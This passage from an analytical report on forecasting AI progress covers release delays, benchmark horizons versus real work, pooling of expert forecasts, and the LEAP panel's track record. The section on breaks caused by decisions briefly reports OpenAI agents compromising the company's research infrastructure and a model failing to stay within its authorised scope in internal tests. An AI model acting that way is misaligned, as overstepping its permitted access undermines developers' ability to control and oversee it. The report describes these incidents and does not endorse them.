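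Usage and revenue can keep growing after the number of customers reaches a ceiling. OpenAI found that daily activity per account was about 50% higher six months after sign-up than in the first month. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Its total revenue over twelve months grew about 13-fold. If both figures cover the same kinds of customer, about 70% of the latest revenue came from existing customers. A Bass curve for the number of customers would not capture most of this growth.

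A revenue trend can also break if a company loses a large customer. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing an average customer from this group would immediately cut revenue by about 5%.

### Breaks caused by decisions

Managers can also break a trend on purpose. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it trained models. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions on Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities.

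In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%. A pause on one model can therefore delay that model much more than it slows the company's research overall. Whether the redirected computing power raises capability later depends on how researchers use it.

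OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September. Around the same time, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This decision mattered more than the model's ability for forecasts of the best public model in October.

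The missing October release may also have affected revenue. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed OpenAI's flat sales in October and November largely on a poor reception for GPT-6.2. But OpenAI launched that model only on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), so it cannot explain the first six or seven weeks of flat sales. The missing release fits the timing better, although price cuts or the end of the September surge would fit it too.

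A capability forecast therefore needs a separate model of release. If C(t) is the best capability inside the companies and L is the delay before release, the public sees C(t − L). A constant delay moves the curve to the right without changing its slope. If the delay itself changes, the growth rate of the public series becomes

public growth = internal growth × (1 − dL/dt)

If internal capability rises by 15 ECI points a year while the delay before release lengthens from two months to five, the public record rises by only 11.25 points that year. An outsider could mistake the companies' caution for a slowdown in research. When the companies shorten the delay again, the outsider would see an acceleration.

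Some models are never released, so the forecast also needs a probability of release. Suppose the public record is 160 points and a finished internal model would score 166. If the company has a 70% chance of releasing it by the forecast date, and nothing else changes, the forecast is a 30% chance of 160 and a 70% chance of 166. The mean is 164.2, although the record would be either 160 or 166. Forecasters have little data for estimating the probability of release, since each case depends on safety tests, competition and the company's policy.

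### Benchmark horizons and real tasks

Even a released model may do less at work than its test results suggest. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the OpenAI and Google data on real tasks to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

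Naam then estimates time horizons from ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. He gets roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its real-task length, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times its real-task length. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated real-task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

The March and October success rates that OpenAI reported in November for two ranges of task length allow a rough check. The lower half of the table comes from drawing a logistic curve, like METR's, through the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

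| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon agrees with Naam's estimate, but partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out his adjustment. The 80% horizon also grows slowly, as he claims. But the 50% horizon in the same data doubles every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart. The two growth rates differ because success improved more on the longer tasks, which made the curve of success against task length shallower.

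The 80% result is also fragile because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours to ones of a few minutes. If success on the longest tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time about 6 months. OpenAI also tracks shorter tasks, and an estimate that includes them should be more reliable.

Agents' success depends on the kind of work as much as on its length. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for inference, the software that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour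 research tasks* (2026) reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

A change in the mix of requests can therefore raise the overall success rate without any improvement in AI. If monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of requests and inference code made up the rest, success would rise from 36% to 52%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its reported gain. This is plausible because, in its September data, use of agents for monitoring and technical help had grown notably since January. But researchers were also delegating higher-level work, which would lower the success rate.

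OpenAI's method adds uncertainty. In September, the company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. If the excluded tasks failed more often than the others, the published success rates are too high.

The best reply to Naam begins with the fact that METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers who are new to the task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and tools. Naam accepts that specialists may be up to ten times as fast. At that ratio, a task that takes OpenAI's researchers 16 minutes could take METR's programmers nearly three hours, which would reduce Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. He thinks the original gaps are too large for this explanation, but it could account for most of them.

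A high success threshold can also understate an agent's usefulness, because someone who can easily check the result may benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at OpenAI's list prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Agents' running time per researcher increased 11-fold from May to October. Researchers do not pay these prices, but in a small internal poll 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

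These replies do not answer Naam's central objection, that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's public estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That difference is far smaller than the near-doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

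A forecaster who uses a benchmark to predict real work should therefore include the ratio between the two as an uncertain quantity. If the ratio is constant and the horizon doubles every four months, real work lags the benchmark by about 7 months at a ratio of 3.3 and about 21 months at a ratio of 41. If the ratio is still growing, as Naam believes, the lag will lengthen each year.

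## Expert panels, and how forecasts of AI have scored

Some quantities in a forecast, such as the chance of another trend break or the ratio between time horizons on benchmarks and on real tasks, have no long data series. Forecasters estimate them by judgement, often by asking several people and pooling the answers. Pooling has the same problem as combining statistical models, because people who read the same charts tend to make the same mistakes.

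### Pooling three probabilities

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The mean is 33% and the median is 30%. A third method uses odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three odds are 1/9, 3/7 and 3/2, and their geometric mean is

(1/9 × 3/7 × 3/2)^(1/3) = 0.41

which corresponds to a probability of 29%.

The methods differ more when someone gives an extreme answer. If the first person says 0.1% instead of 10%, the mean and the median are both 30%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 8%. The lower figure is an improvement if that person had strong evidence, but a serious error if they were careless.

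Extremizing pushes the pooled probability away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power above 1. The teaching slides *Aggregating Forecasts* argue that if three people each say 75%, the best pooled probability is probably higher. A probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1. If all three people started at even odds and each tripled their odds after finding a different piece of evidence, someone who knew all the evidence would have odds of 27 to 1, or 96%.

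How far to push depends on how much the evidence overlaps. If each of n people starts at even odds and has equally strong, normally distributed evidence, and the errors in that evidence have a correlation of ρ, the best power is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The same expression gives the number of independent forecasts in an average. The table applies it to 10%, 30% and 60%. The last two columns give the log score, which is the negative log of the probability given to the outcome, so a lower score is better.

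| Method | Pooled probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33% | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Median | 30% | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 29% | 1.23 | 0.35 |
| Extremized, ρ = 0.8 | 27% | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| Extremized, ρ = 0.5 | 21% | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| Extremized, ρ = 0 | 7% | 2.71 | 0.07 |

Extremizing makes a pooled forecast worse when the forecasters rely on the same information. If three people all say 75% because they read the same METR report, the pooled forecast should stay at 75%. Pushing it to 96% counts one report three times. If such events happen 75% of the time, the push worsens the average log score from 0.56 to 0.86, where lower is better.

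The pooled probability also depends on the starting point. Suppose everyone in the first example began at 10%, because such events are rare. The person who still says 10% has then found no evidence either way, while the other two have found evidence in favour. If their evidence is independent, the pooled probability is 85% rather than 7%. AI forecasts often concern events without precedent, for which people may not agree on a starting point.

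### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts on AI roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP. In its first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

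Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Experts see past values of each quantity and the rules for deciding the outcome. For an uncertain quantity, they usually give a median and the 25% and 75% quantiles. They receive $2,000 a year, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy under scoring rules that reward honest answers. One such rule is the log score, where lower is better. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.61 by saying 30%, 0.69 by saying 50% and 0.76 by saying 10%.

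The experts who responded differed from the invited group as a whole. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found little change, though reweighting can correct only for traits the institute recorded.

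LEAP mostly reports medians, which Murphy and colleagues say perform well in many settings. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the medians of the experts' lower and upper quartiles were 9% and 28%. Averaging the probabilities in all the experts' distributions gives wider quartiles, 7% and 35%, because the combined distribution includes disagreement between experts as well as each expert's uncertainty. Across all such questions, disagreement accounts for 51% of the total variation and individual uncertainty for 49%.

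*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer. Readers pointed out that the survey had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% otherwise, should answer about 22% to that question. The institute corrected its wording, but nobody knows which question each panellist had in mind.

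### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, already close to the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

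The experts' median implied a doubling time of about seven months, the rate in METR's original paper. Doubling every four months would have produced a horizon of 6.4 hours. The panel was also cautious about the longer term. The median forecast for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. From the May measurement, the horizon would pass eight hours in about five months if it doubled every four months, and in about ten months if it doubled every seven.

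Experts also underestimated AI progress on a programming benchmark. In late 2025 they predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. With so few problems, a 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecast for 2026 was too low, but the result is weaker evidence that AI had made five years of expected progress in a few weeks.

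The panel's error on mathematics looks larger. In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. The best score at the time was 19%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier in September 2026. AI had therefore almost certainly passed 75% on the three easier tiers by then.

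### The pilot survey on a sudden acceleration

In the 2025 pilot survey that METR ran with the institute, the eight experts and ten superforecasters disagreed far more about extreme effects on society than about the chance of a threefold acceleration. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

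Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained between them. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about what the acceleration would mean for AGI, and many thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent extreme effects.

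A single pooled number would hide this disagreement and depend heavily on the pooling method. With 18% and 0.5% as the two groups' answers, the mean is 9%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3%.

The sample also limits what we can infer from the medians about wider opinion. METR says that its eight experts were not representative. Even if they had been a random sample, there would be a 7% chance that the median of all such experts lay outside the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer. That range could be very wide, since participants differed by orders of magnitude on several questions.

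The survey was more useful for identifying which evidence could change people's minds. Success at month-long projects would affect the forecasts, but a good result on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would barely affect them because many participants already expected AI to match people on it by 2027.

### Cotra's forecast and its revision

Individual forecasters can update faster than panels. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast what the longest would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised her median because growth might have sped up.

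Seven weeks later Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She thought this figure too imprecise to take literally, but noted that the model had at least once solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. Her January distribution, if it was log-normal, gave that outcome a probability of about 1%.

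Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling time of about 3.3 months, so Cotra assumed growth would stay close to its fastest recent pace. If the unconfirmed figures of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September and a doubling time of 3.6 months are right, the trend reaches about 85 hours by the end of December, much closer to her second forecast than her first. Her January range was too narrow mainly because it barely allowed for a lasting change in the growth rate.

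### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In August 2025, after GPT-5's release, tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the faster-than-exponential curve in AI 2027 reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 stood at 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 ended the year at 27 minutes, more than three doublings short of the forecast. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, the best score had risen by August from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, roughly half of the predicted rise to 85%.

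The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in early 2026 and found that progress on the measurable predictions was very roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario placed two years after publication would take just over three. But this projection is only sound if the pace stays constant and one number can describe measures that fell behind by very different amounts. By November, the group's newer model had erred in the opposite direction, underestimating the acceleration at Anthropic.

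The median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit probabilities, for the arrival of the first general AI system moved later while benchmark scores rose. In December 2024 it was 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. Over the same period, METR's record time horizon rose from less than an hour to at least 16 hours.

The later date need not mean that forecasters became more sceptical. If they give AGI the same chance of arriving each year, every year without it moves the median a year later. The 19 months between the two readings would then account for the whole shift. The Metaculus question also requires a system that can assemble a model car, so software progress alone would not meet its criteria.

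Definitions also explain some of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP. LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Including the 20% chance that they don't moves the median to about 2058.

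### What a few resolved forecasts can show

A longer record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* analyses the 38 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

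| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts had the better average log score, 1.55 against 2.60 (lower is better). If the four results were independent, the experts' probability for all of them together would be 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence for trusting the experts on AI.

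But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so underestimating that speed could produce all four misses. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, they contain about as much information as 1.2 independent errors, and the factor of 65 shrinks to roughly 3. Extremizing would have made these forecasts worse, because raising the odds to the power of 1.5 would have reduced the superforecasters' average probability from 9.7% to 3.4%.

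The same reasoning applies to a run of misses in one direction. If ten errors are independent and a forecaster's medians are sound, the chance that all ten outcomes fall on the same side of the median is 1 in 512. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to 2 in 11, so a run that looks like proof of bias may come from a single error shared by all ten forecasts.

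Checking interval coverage also takes many outcomes. Even when a forecaster's 90% intervals are well calibrated, three or more of ten independent outcomes will fall outside them 7% of the time. Such clusters of misses are more common when errors are correlated.

In the same tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they do not underestimate all technology. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* finds a similar contrast within AI, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated progress in computing power and the number of publications. They may have underestimated how much capability each unit of computing power would produce, a specific error that would be easier to correct than general pessimism.

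Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not beat the extrapolation either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and simple rules do well on such questions. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about the long-term risks, so the scores are little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

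AI systems may eventually provide longer forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026. Developers can backtest AI systems on old questions, which is impossible with people who remember what happened, but the test is fair only if the underlying model did not learn the outcomes in training. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, which the METR pilot relied on. Systems built on the same few language models would probably also share errors.

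### Questions that outlast a benchmark

A forecast can be scored only if its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding what happened, still work when the outcome arrives. AI benchmarks often change before then. In December 2025, traders on the play-money market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* gave a combined probability of 15% to the two highest ranges, 16 to 24 hours and 24 hours or more. An equal split across the six ranges would have given those two 33%. METR then reported "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, so either range could be correct. The traders' log score is 2.2 if the lower range is correct and 3.2 if the higher one is.

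Another market, *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?*, allows a successor to METR to settle the question if it uses a "demonstrably equivalent methodology". The question can then be resolved without METR, but people could disagree about what counts as equivalent. The market measures the doubling from 40 minutes, the trend line's value when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, although METR's later table lists that model at 60 minutes. OpenAI's o3, at 92 minutes, therefore passed the market's 80-minute target without doubling the measured record of 60 minutes.

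Changes to a benchmark's questions cause similar trouble. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so a forecast from 2025 could resolve differently on the old and new versions. LiveCodeBench Pro regularly replaces its problems, and LEAP's question counts the best score on any set, so each new set gives a model another chance at a high score. A model with a true success rate of 20% has a 16% chance of solving at least five of 15 problems, but a 51% chance of doing so on at least one of four sets.

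Precise criteria can also exclude an event that resembles the one people had in mind. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median answer was 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that on 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

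A question about time horizons should therefore specify the task set, how to treat lower bounds and cheating, and what happens if METR stops using those tasks. One way to handle a change of tasks is to convert the threshold using models measured on both the old and new sets. If their time horizons are 1.55 times as long on the new tasks, as GPT-5's was in January, a threshold of 24 hours becomes 37 hours. The ratio varies between models, so the question should also specify which models to use.
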